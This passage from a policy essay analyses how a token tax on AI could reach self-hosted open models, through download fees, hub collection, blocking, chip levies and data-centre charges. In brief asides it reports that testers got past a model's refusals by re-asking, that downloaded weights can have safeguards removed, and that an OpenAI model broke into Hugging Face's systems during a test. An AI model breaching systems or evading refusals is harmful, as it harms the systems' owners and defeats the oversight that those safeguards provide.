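The formula also makes self-hosting look better than it is, because it assumes that the server is always busy. To produce 11,760 million tokens in a month, the server would have to handle about 4,500 tokens a second, day and night. A firm that works only in office hours would need about 18,600 a second, which may be more than one server can manage. Hosting companies avoid much of this problem because they have customers in many time zones and process their requests together. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips got 11 to 20 times as much accuracy from each unit of energy when they handled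 64 queries at once instead of one.

A hosted price of $2 is also well above what many customers pay. In AISI's tests, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 (46 cents per million tokens) and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The break-even volume is very sensitive to the hosted price.

| Hosted price per million tokens | Break-even without tax (million tokens a month) | Break-even with a 50-cent tax |
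|---|---|---|
| $2.00 (illustrative) | 11,760 | 9,090 |
| $0.68 (average in Ramp's data) | 52,630 | 22,730 |
| $0.46 (GLM-5.2 in AISI's tests) | 125,000 | 30,300 |

At low prices the tax lowers the threshold much more, by 57% in the second row and 76% in the third, but a single server could not produce most of these volumes. If its limit were 20 billion tokens a month, the server alone would cost at least $1 per million tokens, and running costs would bring the total to at least $1.30. A customer who pays 68 cents would pay $1.18 with the tax, so self-hosting would still cost more than buying at any scale. In this example the tax would have to exceed 62 cents before anyone paying 68 cents saved money by switching.

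DeepSeek's paid service costs a little over 1 cent per million tokens, which is less than the self-hosting firm's electricity in the example. But agents read the same text repeatedly, and providers usually charge less for repeated text, so this price would not apply to ordinary work. A self-hosting firm would also save on repeated text.

A modest tax on large open models probably wouldn't lead most customers to self-host, because competition among hosting companies keeps prices low enough that paying the tax would cost them less than buying a server. But a tax several times as high, which a government worried about catastrophic accidents might want, would raise the price with tax above $1.30 for nearly everyone. Self-hosting would then be cheaper for any customer large enough to keep a server busy.

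### Users who do not decide on cost

Some organisations run their own models even when it costs more. They may not want to send data to a provider, or may want to train the model further on their own documents. AISI adds that no provider can change or withdraw a downloaded model. A tax would strengthen these motives only a little, but it would make the decision easier for a company that was already close to leaving its provider.

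Criminals may have the strongest reason to self-host, because a hosting company can monitor requests and ban customers. AISI notes that users can often remove a downloaded model's safeguards, and its testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone willing to pay that would hardly change plans over a 50-cent tax. Some of the most dangerous use may therefore already be self-hosted, regardless of the tax. If so, the share of tokens that escape the tax would understate the share of harm that escapes it.

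### Small models on computers people already own

For a person who already has a suitable laptop or gaming card, F is close to zero, so self-hosting is cheaper whenever the hosted price plus the tax exceeds the cost of electricity.

Even so, few individuals would bother to self-host. Someone who uses 2 million tokens a month would save $1 in tax, which is hardly worth an evening of installing software. An app maker with a million such users has a much stronger incentive, because buying their tokens from a hosting company would mean $1 million a month in tax. It could instead build a small model into the app that runs on customers' phones and laptops. The customers might not notice, and there would be no token sale to tax.

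The app maker could choose to move only some of its queries. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day's traffic of 80.2 million queries, with four small models on Apple computers and a large model in a data centre. The small models could correctly answer 80.7% of the queries. Software that recognised 80% of those queries and sent all the others to the large model cut the total cost by 59% compared with using the large model for everything. At those rates, the small models would handle nearly two-thirds of the queries.

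A token tax would add to the saving from self-hosting, since it would apply only to queries sent to the data centre. Tax revenue would probably fall by a smaller percentage than the number of those queries, because the long and difficult tasks, which use the most tokens, would tend to stay with the paid service.

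## Could the download, or the site that serves it, be taxed?

A government could charge a fixed fee for every download and make the model hub collect it, but this would be a poor substitute for a tax on use. Hubs count file requests, many of them made by automated software, and a company needs only one copy to run a model on a thousand machines. The country would also need some power over the hub's owner, and the largest hub is owned by an American company. Blocking hubs that refused to pay would deter casual users but few others. In the United States, the fee would also face a serious constitutional challenge.

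### What a download count measures

Hugging Face is the largest hub, with more than 18 million users and 3 million models, according to Nvidia figures in Business Standard's *Nvidia's $12.9 billion Hugging Face bet is about more than AI models*. A model usually consists of many files, so counting every file would exaggerate the number of downloads. Hugging Face instead counts requests for one file, normally the small configuration file that describes the model's structure, according to its *Models Download Stats*.

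Hugging Face's download count includes requests that only check whether a file has changed. Software that runs models often sends such a request when it starts, so someone who downloaded the weights months ago can keep adding to the count without downloading them again. The count can also be inflated by GGUF, a format for compressed models that run on personal computers. One page may offer the same model at a dozen levels of compression, and because Hugging Face counts every GGUF file, a person who copies the whole page registers a dozen downloads.

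Hugging Face could count model downloads more accurately. Its *Datasets Download Stats* explains that all files one internet address fetches from a dataset within five minutes count as a single download. The published model counts have no such filter. In the forum thread *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users also noticed in July 2026 that the all-time totals of several models had fallen from one day to the next, and could not tell whether this was a bug or a correction. A tax authority would need to know the reason for such drops before it billed anyone based on the counts.

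Open models have been downloaded billions of times. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, counted 2.04 billion downloads of about 1,500 language models by March 2026, six times as many as a year earlier. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion (56%), American models for 723 million (35%) and European models for 163 million (8%). Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, used Hugging Face's internal logs and counted at most one download per user per day. They found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of every kind, including image and speech models, between June 2020 and August 2025. Among models less than a year old at the end of that period, China's share of downloads was 17.1% and America's 15.8%. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* puts Chinese models at 41% of Hugging Face downloads over the past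 year.

The Chinese share therefore ranges from 17% to 56%, depending mainly on which models the researchers include. These figures are of little use for a tax because they sort downloads by the developer's country, and a tax on use in France needs to know how many of the downloaders were in France. Even the developer's country is often missing. Longpre and colleagues assigned no country to the individuals and online groups whose models made up 57.6% of the recent downloads in their data. A fee that applied equally to domestic and foreign models would at least not require knowing the developer's country.

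### Why a fee per download would miss its target

Much of the traffic comes from machines that are not putting the models to use. For example, Longpre and colleagues note that vLLM, a popular program for running language models, automatically downloads a small, old model, OPT-125M, whenever its developers run certain tests. Under a $1 download fee, the volunteers who maintain vLLM would owe money for each test. Lambert and Brand warn that automatic testing and repeated downloads inflate the counts of small models in particular. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family had 32.9 million downloads, about as many as OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

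Most downloads are of small models. Longpre and colleagues found that the median model downloaded in 2025 had 406 million parameters, while the mean was about 20 billion. So half of the downloads were of models much too small to worry anyone who wants an AI risk tax. A government could charge nothing for small models and thousands of dollars for the largest, which would be an improvement, but the charge would still not depend on how much each downloader used the model.

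Modified copies complicate a graduated fee. Groups such as LM Studio's user community, which compress and repackage other developers' models, accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads in the data of Longpre and colleagues. According to Just Security, people have derived over 200,000 models from Qwen alone. If the fee covered only a list of dangerous models, officials would have to decide which of these copies belonged on it, and a renamed copy would escape the fee until somebody noticed. Uploaders can name the parent model on the hub, but they fill in that label themselves. Longpre and colleagues paid trained people $25 an hour to check the details of just 2,875 models rather than rely on the hub's labels.

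A fee would also discourage repeat downloads, which software makes because they are free. Suppose a firm's test system downloads a model 200 times a day. At $1 a download, the firm would owe $73,000 a year, so its engineers would spend an afternoon setting up a local copy, and the firm would then owe $1. Lambert and Brand point out that large deployments often work this way already and can count as a single download. Most of the remaining downloads would be first-time ones, many of them by hobbyists and students.

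Users also don't have to go to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand note that other platforms, such as Alibaba's ModelScope, carry meaningful traffic that their figures leave out. On a file-sharing network, users send one another pieces of a file, and no website serves it. In 2023 Meta gave selected researchers access to its first Llama model, and within about a week somebody had put the weights on such a network. Later that year the French developer Mistral released a model by posting a file-sharing link. Size is a small obstacle, since a one-gigabit office connection can download the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3's weights in about three and a half hours.

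### The hub as tax collector

Collecting a tax from the hub is still more practical than collecting it from millions of users, and governments have had a lot of success with collecting tax through online shopping platforms. After the US Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that states could make out-of-state sellers collect sales tax, states required platforms such as Amazon and Etsy to collect it for their merchants. Since July 2021, the EU has treated marketplaces as the seller, for VAT purposes, of many goods that foreign merchants sell through them.

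The arrangement works because the platform handles the money. If a customer pays $110 for a $100 lamp, the platform keeps $10 for the tax authority and passes on the rest, less its commission. This works even if the merchant is in another country and doesn't know about the tax.

When the price is zero, no money passes through the hub. To collect a fee from downloaders, it would need an account, an address and a payment card for every user. Hubs can already do part of this. Some developers require people to accept conditions or give their details before downloading, and Longpre and colleagues found that models with such restrictions made up more than 3.6% of downloads. Alternatively, the hub could pay the fee itself. In February 2026 Qwen and the next eight developers had about 225 million downloads, so a worldwide fee of $1 per download would have cost Hugging Face about $225 million for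 that month alone. If the hub paid, users would see no price and have no reason to use the models less.

Hugging Face knows roughly where its downloads go. It sells large customers a record of every request for their models, including the time, the country and city, and a scrambled identifier for the user's account or internet address, according to Hugging Face's *Publisher Analytics*. A hub could therefore charge for downloads from France but not for those from Japan. But the record shows the country of the machine that made the request. A French company's download to a rented server in Virginia would be recorded as American, as would a download by someone in Paris using a virtual private network (VPN) that routes traffic through the United States.

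A hub abroad may refuse to register for the fee. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so the US government could compel it, but any other government would have to threaten its paid business. Hugging Face sells subscriptions and computing, and a country could forbid local companies to buy them until Hugging Face registered. The threat would be serious in a large market, but it would not affect a hub with no paying customers in the country.

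Hugging Face might also stop serving a country that imposed such a tax. Canada passed a law in 2023 that would have made large platforms pay publishers for news, and Meta, which made little money from news there, responded by removing it from Facebook and Instagram in Canada. Hugging Face would likewise lose little by refusing free downloads to a medium-sized country. The government would then collect nothing, and the country's researchers would lose a great deal, including speech recognisers and medical image models as well as Kimi K3.

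### Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face

In September 2026 Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion, but the purchase has not closed. The US Justice Department is asking whether it would give Nvidia control of a key distribution point for AI, according to an October article by Stan (2026), *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*. Jensen Huang, who had championed open models as Nvidia's chief executive, resigned in November. Pragya (2026), in *What would Jensen Huang's Nvidia exit mean for open-source AI?*, still expected the deal to close in the first half of 2027, though Hugging Face gave no update on its status.

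Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face would make the hub easier to tax. Nvidia can afford a fee, sells chips almost everywhere, and could not easily leave a country that buys billions of dollars' worth of them. A tax authority with no leverage over Hugging Face would therefore have substantial leverage over its parent. But Nvidia might choose to pay, because it profits when people run models, whoever made them, and free weights help to sell chips. If it treated the fee as a marketing expense, the government would collect revenue but users would go on as before, which is a poor result for a tax meant to change behavior.

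Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face could also spread downloads across more hubs. The Indian Express' *Nvidia to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion* (2026) reports that Nvidia has promised to keep the hub open to every model builder and not to require its own chips, but that rival chipmakers are likely to be more reluctant to rely on it. Some may support other hubs. A government that had an arrangement with Hugging Face would then need arrangements with several hubs, probably including one run by a Chinese company.

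### Whether blocking would help

When a website will not comply, the usual response is to make internet providers block it. British courts did this to film piracy sites. Providers blocked The Pirate Bay, then the dominant site, in May 2012, 19 more sites in late 2013, and another 53 in November 2014. Economists compared people who had used the blocked sites with people who had not, before and after each order.

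An early version of the study found that the Pirate Bay order had little effect on legal viewing because people turned to other sources. Blocking many sites worked better. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) found that the 2014 round of blocking reduced piracy and increased affected users' visits to legal subscription sites by 7% to 12%. An earlier report on the same round, *Website Blocking Revisited* (2016), found that visits to the blocked sites fell by 90%, with no rise in visits to piracy sites that remained open.

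The published paper attributes the difference to the effort of searching for a new site and learning to use it. A user who loses one favourite site can ask a friend for another, but may give up and pay for Netflix after losing 53 at once.

The film industry has an interest in this research. In a 2018 draft of the paper, Danaher, Smith and Telang disclosed that their research programme at Carnegie Mellon University received unrestricted gifts from the Motion Picture Association of America, which they said had no control over the work. The studies also cover only a few months after each order. A 2024 follow-up confirmed the earlier results, but TorrentFreak's article on it, *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds*, quotes no evidence on whether people eventually returned to piracy, and Danaher acknowledges the gap.

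Blocking would probably reduce downloads of model weights less than the piracy results suggest. An extra half hour of searching adds up for a film fan who needs the site every week, but a company needs it only once to get a model. The company can tolerate a day of inconvenience for a file it will run for a year, especially if the alternative is thousands of dollars a month in token tax. Blocking a hub would also do far more damage than blocking a piracy site, since most of what Hugging Face hosts would be lawful and harmless under any plausible tax.

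A government with an AI risk tax, however, would have an easier goal than film studios do. Studios want former pirates to become customers, and most did not. The government would be satisfied if former self-hosters either paid for a taxed service or stopped using the model, since both would reduce untaxed risk. Businesses would also respond to the law itself, not just the block, and few companies with a legal department would download weights from a file-sharing network to save on tax.

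China's block on Hugging Face has not kept Chinese developers away from open models. Since 2023, people in mainland China have generally needed a VPN to reach the site. Volunteers set up a mirror that passes on copies of the same files, and users can direct Hugging Face's standard software to it by changing one setting. Alibaba's ModelScope also offers many of the same models directly. Chinese developers still publish on Hugging Face, and their models now lead the download counts.

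But China's block is an imperfect test of how well a determined government could block access, because the authorities have tolerated the mirrors and have not publicly explained the block. A government protecting a tax would have to block the mirrors too, as the British courts did with piracy sites, and would probably have to do so again every few months.

### The argument over Kimi K3

In the summer of 2026, the United States came close to testing how far a government can restrict downloads. *Kimi's Tightrope*, by Graham and Xu, describes how Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July and published the weights later that month. The model was nearly as capable as leading American ones and cost much less to use, and some officials wanted to keep it out of the country.

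They had two main arguments. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had trained K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models, a practice called distillation, and had used Nvidia chips that US rules barred it from having. Nvidia's chief executive disagreed, according to Stan's *White House* (2026). The other argument concerned safety. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that developers cannot withdraw weights or update their safeguards after release, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank.

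In 2025, the US Commerce Department circulated draft rules that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, but colleagues who feared for innovation blocked them, according to Axios reporting cited in Global Times' *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety*. The Week's *AI*, also citing Axios, reports that officials discussed an order under which American companies could host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. That order would have covered hosting companies but probably not a firm that ran the weights on its own servers.

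The opponents included the start-up accelerator Y Combinator and 178 other founders and companies, who signed a letter on 22 July. It cited a survey in which nearly half the founders who replied used open-weight models in their products. Two days later Nvidia, Microsoft, Dell and other large companies published a letter arguing that open models keep the AI market competitive. JP Schnapper-Casteras, a venture-capital lawyer writing for the Atlantic Council, gave the example of an OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Hugging Face investigated with a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines because the hosted models it tried had blocked the work.

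Schnapper-Casteras also asked how a ban would treat an American company that ran a Chinese model on local servers, a Chinese model that an American start-up had improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. A fee on downloads of foreign models would raise the same questions, while a fee on all downloads would avoid them because it would apply no matter who made the model. But the companies that signed the July letters would probably oppose a fee on all downloads, since it would also cover American developers' models.

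The most useful exchange for tax purposes was about whether a ban could be enforced. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposed a general ban but wanted the government to forbid models that failed safety tests. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) quotes the journalist Tony Peng's objection that weights spread around the world within minutes of publication, so a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run them on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's machines, all of which American law can reach. He adds that driving a model underground would make it unattractive to ordinary companies and users.

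A corrective tax needs to change the behaviour of ordinary businesses that use a great deal of AI. MacCarthy's mechanism would work on many of them, though Peng is right about criminals. MacCarthy's argument is weaker for a tax than for a ban, because a hub can refuse to serve a forbidden model altogether, whereas a fee lets the download go ahead and leaves later use unmeasured.

The opponents of restrictions have mostly prevailed. The administration's voluntary safety review, in which companies let officials examine frontier models before release, covers only closed models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the administration had issued no general ban and had not put any Chinese developer on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, over distillation. It had instead relied on bans on government purchases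 and support for American open models, while companies such as Anthropic made their own models harder to copy. In November the Commerce Department tightened its rules on China, but VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes limits on renting computing power to Chinese companies, which do not restrict American downloads.

Restrictions could yet come from the exporting country. On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many of them in AI, to its export-control list, and required companies to register such exports in the meantime. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) notes that the ministry has not settled what counts as exporting a model. If China decided that publishing weights was an export, it could forbid its developers to release them, a power that importing countries lack.

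### A tax on the means of publishing

In the United States, the tax would face a legal objection even if it were easy to collect. Publishing weights is arguably a form of speech, and the Supreme Court distrusts special taxes on publishers. The leading case is *Minneapolis Star* (1983). Minnesota exempted newspapers from its sales tax but charged them 4% on the paper and ink they used beyond the first $100,000 worth each year. Only a handful of newspapers were large enough to owe anything, and the *Minneapolis Star and Tribune* paid about two-thirds of the total.

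The Court struck the tax down, although nobody had shown that Minnesota meant to punish the paper. The majority reasoned that a government that can tax the press separately can threaten it, while a tax on all businesses carries little such danger because they will all resist an excessive rate. Minnesota needed a very strong reason to treat newspapers differently, and raising revenue was not enough, since it could have raised the same money from businesses generally. The Court also objected to the $100,000 exemption, which concentrated the tax on a few large papers.

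A download fee would have troubling similarities to Minnesota's tax. It would fall on the distribution of published files, and in practice one or two hubs would pay nearly all of it. Exempting small models makes sense as risk policy, but to a judge it would look much like the exemption for small newspapers.

The usual reply is that weights are more like machinery than newspapers, because people download them for what they make a computer do, not to read them. American appeals courts have held that computer code can be protected speech, but in 2001 one of them upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law addressed what the program did and not what it expressed. No appeals court appears to have decided how far this reasoning applies to weights.

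An AI risk tax would also have a better justification than Minnesota's ink tax, because a general tax on business could not make users pay for expected harm. Minnesota claimed that the ink tax replaced the sales tax that newspapers did not pay, but the Court answered that the state had never explained why it did not apply the sales tax instead. A government that taxed hosted AI by the token could explain why it taxed downloads differently, since a free download involves no sale.

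But the Court gave Minnesota another answer, which would be harder for the government to overcome. It doubted that judges could reliably compare the burden of a substitute tax with that of the tax it replaced. Minnesota's two taxes at least both rose with the size of the newspaper. A flat fee on a download has no stable relation to a token tax, so the government would be asking judges to treat two charges as equivalent when they could differ a hundredfold for the same user.

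Foreign developers would have a weak First Amendment case, because the Supreme Court has held that foreign organisations abroad have no rights under the amendment. Their American readers could still bring a challenge under it. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required people to request foreign communist propaganda in writing before the post office would deliver it. A rule requiring Americans to register before downloading Chinese weights would draw comparisons to that law, though a court might well decide that a model is not propaganda.

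A tax on all AI use would be easier to defend in court. In 1991 the Supreme Court allowed Arkansas to extend its general sales tax to cable television while newspapers remained exempt, because the tax did not single out the press or target particular ideas. By that reasoning, a charge on anyone who runs a model would be legally safer than a charge on those who publish one. It would also be more closely tied to the harm.

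## Could the chips and computers that run the models be taxed?

Hardware is the easiest part of self-hosted use to tax. A graphics card has a price and a seller, and if it is imported, the importer files customs papers, which nobody does for a downloaded model. But a levy on a machine has to be based on an estimate of how its owner will use it. The levy would usually be a poor match for actual use of laptops and gaming cards. It would be a better match for data-centre chips, especially if owners could reclaim part of it by proving that they used their chips less than the government assumed.

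Governments have often chosen taxes because they were easy to collect. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (2026), the US government relied on tariffs and excise duties early in the Industrial Revolution largely because collecting money at ports and distilleries was much easier than collecting it from every person and business. A tax on chips would be similarly easy to collect, since a few companies design most of the chips that run large models. The tax would also apply equally to domestic and imported hardware.

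### From a tax per token to a levy per machine

A levy that stands in for a token tax should equal the tax the owner would have paid over the machine's life. Suppose the machine writes s tokens a second while it is working, works for a share u of the time and lasts T seconds. If the tax is t dollars per token, the levy is

L = t × s × u × T

Suppose a personal computer writes 50 tokens a second, runs a model 5% of the time (72 minutes a day), and lasts four years. It runs the model for about 6.3 million seconds and writes about 315 million tokens. At 50 cents per million tokens, the levy is $158. If it runs the model half the time, it writes about 3.15 billion tokens and the levy is $1,577.

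These figures assume that the owner pays the tax as the model generates tokens. A tax charged at purchase would be paid up to four years earlier, so at 5% interest, an upfront tax of about $143 would be equivalent to $158 paid over time.

The speed is also uncertain because it depends on the model. To write each token, a computer has to read from memory all the parameters the model uses for that token, so larger models generally run more slowly. A machine that writes 50 tokens a second with a 27-billion-parameter model might write about 340 with a 4-billion-parameter one. At 5% use and 50 cents per million tokens, the owner of the smaller model should then pay $1,064, although that model is less capable and presumably less dangerous.

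A government could avoid this result by taxing arithmetic operations instead of tokens. Irwin and colleagues, who prefer a token tax, accept that operations may be easier to audit. Their main objection is that if a developer finds a way to write the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, the tax halves even though the output is worth just as much. The objection also applies to harm, since a phishing email written with less computation is just as dangerous. But larger models need more operations per token, so a tax on operations would at least fall more heavily on strong models than on weak ones. Operations also suit a hardware levy because the manufacturer knows a chip's maximum operations per second when it is sold.

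A customs tariff on chips would be a cruder version of the levy. On a $2,500 gaming card, a 6.3% tariff would raise the same $158, and customs officers already know how to collect one. But it would apply only to imports, so a country that makes chips would leave its own untaxed. A tariff on chips alone would also encourage importers to bring in finished computers containing them. And if a shortage doubled the price of the card, the charge would double while the expected harm stayed the same.

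### Who would pay too much and who too little

Suppose the government assumes 5% use and charges $158 for every machine of this kind. Few owners would pay the right amount.

| What the owner does with the machine | Tokens in four years | Token tax at 50 cents per million | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never runs a model | 0 | $0 | $158 |
| Tries a model and deletes it | 10 million | $5 | $158 |
| Runs a model 5% of the time | 315 million | $158 | $158 |
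| Runs a model half the time | 3,154 million | $1,577 | $158 |
| Runs a model day and night | 6,307 million | $3,154 | $158 |

A marketing business that wanted 100 billion tokens would need 16 of these machines running continuously. It would pay about $2,500 in levies, compared with $50,000 under the token tax.

The levy also does nothing to discourage use once the owner has paid it. A business that gains 30 cents per million tokens would stop under a tax of 50 cents per million but continue under the levy, because further use adds no tax. The levy can only affect the decision to buy a machine, and $158 on a $2,500 card is unlikely to deter many buyers with a serious use for it.

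Most people buy gaming cards to play games. If one buyer in ten runs a model 5% of the time and the others never do, a levy that raises the right total would be about $16 a card. The other nine would each pay $16 for harm they did not cause, and the tenth would pay a tenth of the proper amount. Scientists would also pay the levy. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, lists drug discovery, weather forecasting and medical imaging among the work that a tax on computing would make more expensive.

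A levy could at least vary with memory, which limits the size of the model a machine can run. It would be zero on an office laptop with 8 GB and highest on a machine with 128 GB. Film editors also buy machines with a lot of memory, so the levy would still fall on some people who don't run models, though on fewer than a flat levy would.

The levy would not cover machines already in use. If machines last four years and sales are steady, only a quarter of those in use would have been taxed a year after the levy began, and it would take four years to cover them all. Businesses would also buy early. A company that expected a large levy in January could stock up on servers in December and run them untaxed for as long as they lasted.

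### What copyright levies show

The closest working precedent is a copyright levy. EU law lets member states allow people to copy music and films for private use, as long as the copyright owners receive fair compensation. Because nobody can count the copies people make at home, Spain, the Netherlands and Austria, among others, adopted a levy on the things people copy onto. According to the law firm DORDA, the Austrian levy covers computer hard disks and the storage in mobile phones.

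In *Padawan SL v Sociedad General de Autores y Editores de España (SGAE)* (2010), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a state may charge the businesses that supply copying equipment, because they can pass the cost on in the price. The court reasoned that the person who makes the copy should in principle pay, but that states would struggle to identify private users, and each person's copying may do too little harm to justify a bill. A government trying to tax people who run models on their own laptops would face the same practical problem.

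The judges also tied the size of the levy to the harm that private copying causes to authors. Under the directive behind the levy, states should consider whether copy protection limits the copying, and they may not need to charge anything where the harm would be minimal. The equivalent for AI would be to exempt machines that can't hold a model that poses a significant risk.

The copyright levy has a much easier goal than an AI risk tax, however, because it is meant to compensate authors and can do so even if people make as many copies as before. An AI risk tax is supposed to reduce harm, and a charge that people pay once and then forget does little to reduce it.

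The Spanish dispute also shows how a levy can fall on the wrong people. Padawan sold blank discs and MP3 players, and SGAE, which collects money for authors, demanded the levy on its sales from 2002 to 2004. According to the Kluwer Copyright Blog, a court in Barcelona ordered Padawan to pay €16,759.25 plus interest. Padawan objected that Spain charged the levy however buyers intended to use the products, including for professional work.

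On this point the Court of Justice largely sided with Padawan. A levy must be linked to presumed private copying, so a state cannot charge it indiscriminately, in particular on equipment that clearly serves other purposes and never reaches private users. But the state may presume that private buyers use all of a device's functions, including copying, without proving that any of them copied anything.

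Such a presumption is reasonable for an MP3 player, which is mostly used to copy music, but it would be a poor one for a gaming card and a better one for a data-centre chip designed for AI. The copyright levy exempts professional users because they are not making private copies, but an AI risk tax is aimed mainly at businesses that use models heavily. It would instead have to exempt people and organisations that do not run models, and they are much harder to recognise at the point of sale.

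One solution is to charge everyone and refund those who should not have paid. In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted a levy on every first sale of recording media in a country if practical difficulties justify it and buyers have an effective right to a refund. According to DWW's *Austrian court dismisses claim against Amazon for payment of private copying levies*, the Commercial Court in Vienna then rejected the collecting society's claims, partly because the refund right was little known.

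Refunds would be harder still for AI. A hospital can show that it bought blank discs to store X-rays, but a gamer can hardly prove that a graphics card never ran a language model in four years. Almost no gamer would get a refund if tax officials demanded real proof, but if they accepted a signed statement, people who had run models would sign it too.

### Sellers and servers abroad

Some cross-border sales also escaped the levy on blank media. Opus, a German company, sold blank media to Dutch customers through Dutch-language websites. Under its contract, a carrier delivered the goods in the customer's name, although Opus had hired the carrier. Dutch law made the importer pay, and Opus argued that its customers were the importers. Two Dutch courts agreed, which in practice meant that nobody would pay, because the collecting society could not easily find thousands of individual buyers.

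In *Thuiskopie v Opus* (2011), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a state's duty is the same wherever the seller is located. A state that introduces the levy must ensure that it collects the money for harm on its own territory. If it cannot collect the levy from buyers, its courts must interpret national law so that the commercial seller pays.

That duty came from EU copyright law, so it wouldn't apply to a chip levy, but a government could write a similar rule into its own tax law, treating any shop that aimed its sales at the country's residents as the importer. The rule would work well against a company in a neighbouring country with similar courts and less well against a small web shop on another continent. But a graphics card, unlike a download, has to be physically shipped, and customs can hold the parcel until somebody pays.

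Renting is a bigger gap, because a law firm can hire servers in another country, load DeepSeek's weights onto them and import nothing. The Austrian collecting society Austro-Mechana had the same difficulty when it tried to collect the copyright levy from Strato, a German company that rents out cloud storage. Strato said that it sold a service, not storage media. According to Morrison Foerster's *Are Cloud Service Providers Subject to Copyright Levies?*, it also argued that its Austrian customers had already paid the levy in the price of the phones and computers they uploaded files from.

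According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The ‘private copying’ exception under the Copyright Directive* (2022), a copy on a rented server counts as private copying, but a state need not charge the cloud company if copyright owners are compensated some other way. It may charge the producer or importer of the servers instead. If a state charges levies on several devices used in the same act of copying, the total must not exceed the possible harm to copyright owners.

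A levy on AI chips would need a similar limit, because a hosting company would otherwise pay once on its chips and again on the tokens it sells. The simplest remedy is to let the company deduct the chip levy from its token tax. A levy on imported servers would not cover servers that stay abroad. The government would have to tax the rental of those servers instead, which at least produces an invoice.

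### Registers and meters for advanced chips

The deduction suggests a better way to tax data-centre chips. The government could assume that every such chip works at full capacity, charge accordingly and refund the difference to owners who prove that their chips did less. Hosting companies would recover the money through their token tax, and only owners who did not show their records would pay the full amount.

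If an eight-chip server can produce at most 20 billion tokens a month, it can produce 960 billion over four years, and the levy would be $480,000, or $60,000 a chip. A law firm that ran only a billion tokens a month would owe $24,000 over that time and could reclaim the rest. But at 5% interest, tying up $480,000 for one year would cost the firm another $24,000. A $60,000 levy on a chip that fits in a suitcase would also encourage smuggling.

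Monthly charges would avoid the large deposit, but the government would need to know who owned each chip. Irwin and colleagues point to an earlier proposal for an international register of advanced chips, which would let governments track the organisations able to train and run the strongest models. Tax officials could use the register to find out whom to bill. They could not use it to work out how much to charge, because it would record the chips' owners and locations but not how much the chips were used.

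A tax on chip use would require a way to measure that use. Some chips have a secure area, called a trusted execution environment, where software can run that the owner can't alter, and the chip can sign a record of what ran there. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study whether this could verify how owners use their chips, and whether on-chip mechanisms could track the chips themselves. As of 2026, they treat these as open questions, along with whether the register is feasible. The methods would also have to protect confidential data and avoid slowing the models too much.

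Counting the hours a chip works would probably be much simpler than counting tokens, but the meter could not distinguish a language model from a weather simulation. The secure area would need to recognise the software to do that, and many companies would object to giving a tax authority that kind of access. If the levy assumed full use, however, the meter could be voluntary. A company could refuse it and pay the maximum, while a weather service would have a strong financial reason to accept it.

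A register of advanced chips would work for the largest open models, which need one or more data-centre servers. It would leave out gaming cards and laptops, which run smaller models that lag behind the best. How much that matters depends on whether the danger comes mainly from the newest models or also from older ones.

### Charging for data-centre computing or electricity

A government could also tax what data centres sell or consume instead of the chips. Faivre and Cen consider a sales tax on data-centre computing, such as server time, which the operator would add to its customers' bills. Unlike a token tax, this would cover training as well as inference, and it would cover firms that rent machines to run open weights. Because these firms buy the computing, a border adjustment could apply to servers abroad as it would to any other imported service.

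The rate of a tax on server rental would be a rough guess, because the right amount depends on how many tokens each customer produces. If a rented server costs $20,000 a month and can produce 20 billion tokens, then at 50 cents per million tokens, a customer who keeps it fully busy should pay $10,000 in tax, or 50% of the bill. A customer who produces only a billion tokens should pay $500, or 2.5%, and one who uses the server for something other than AI should pay nothing. A single rate of 20% would be right only for a customer who produced 8 billion tokens.

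Faivre and Cen also warn that large companies could avoid a tax on bought computing by building their own data centres. The government could extend the tax to companies' own computing, but they don't buy that computing, so it has no price and the charge would have to be a fixed sum per unit. For a law firm with servers in its own building, this would be similar to the register and monthly charge for chips.

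Another proposal is an excise duty on data centres' electricity and water, which utilities already meter. It would cover everything a data centre does, including the training that a token tax leaves out. The operator would pay it and probably pass the cost on to AI companies and their customers.

If a million tokens take three kilowatt-hours, a tax of 50 cents per million tokens would equal an electricity tax of almost 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. That would raise an electricity price of 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to nearly 27 cents. Banks and video services that use the same data centres would pay the same rate unless officials could separate AI from other work, which Faivre and Cen think would be difficult. An operator that halved the electricity used per token would also halve its tax per token, though the harm from each token would not change.

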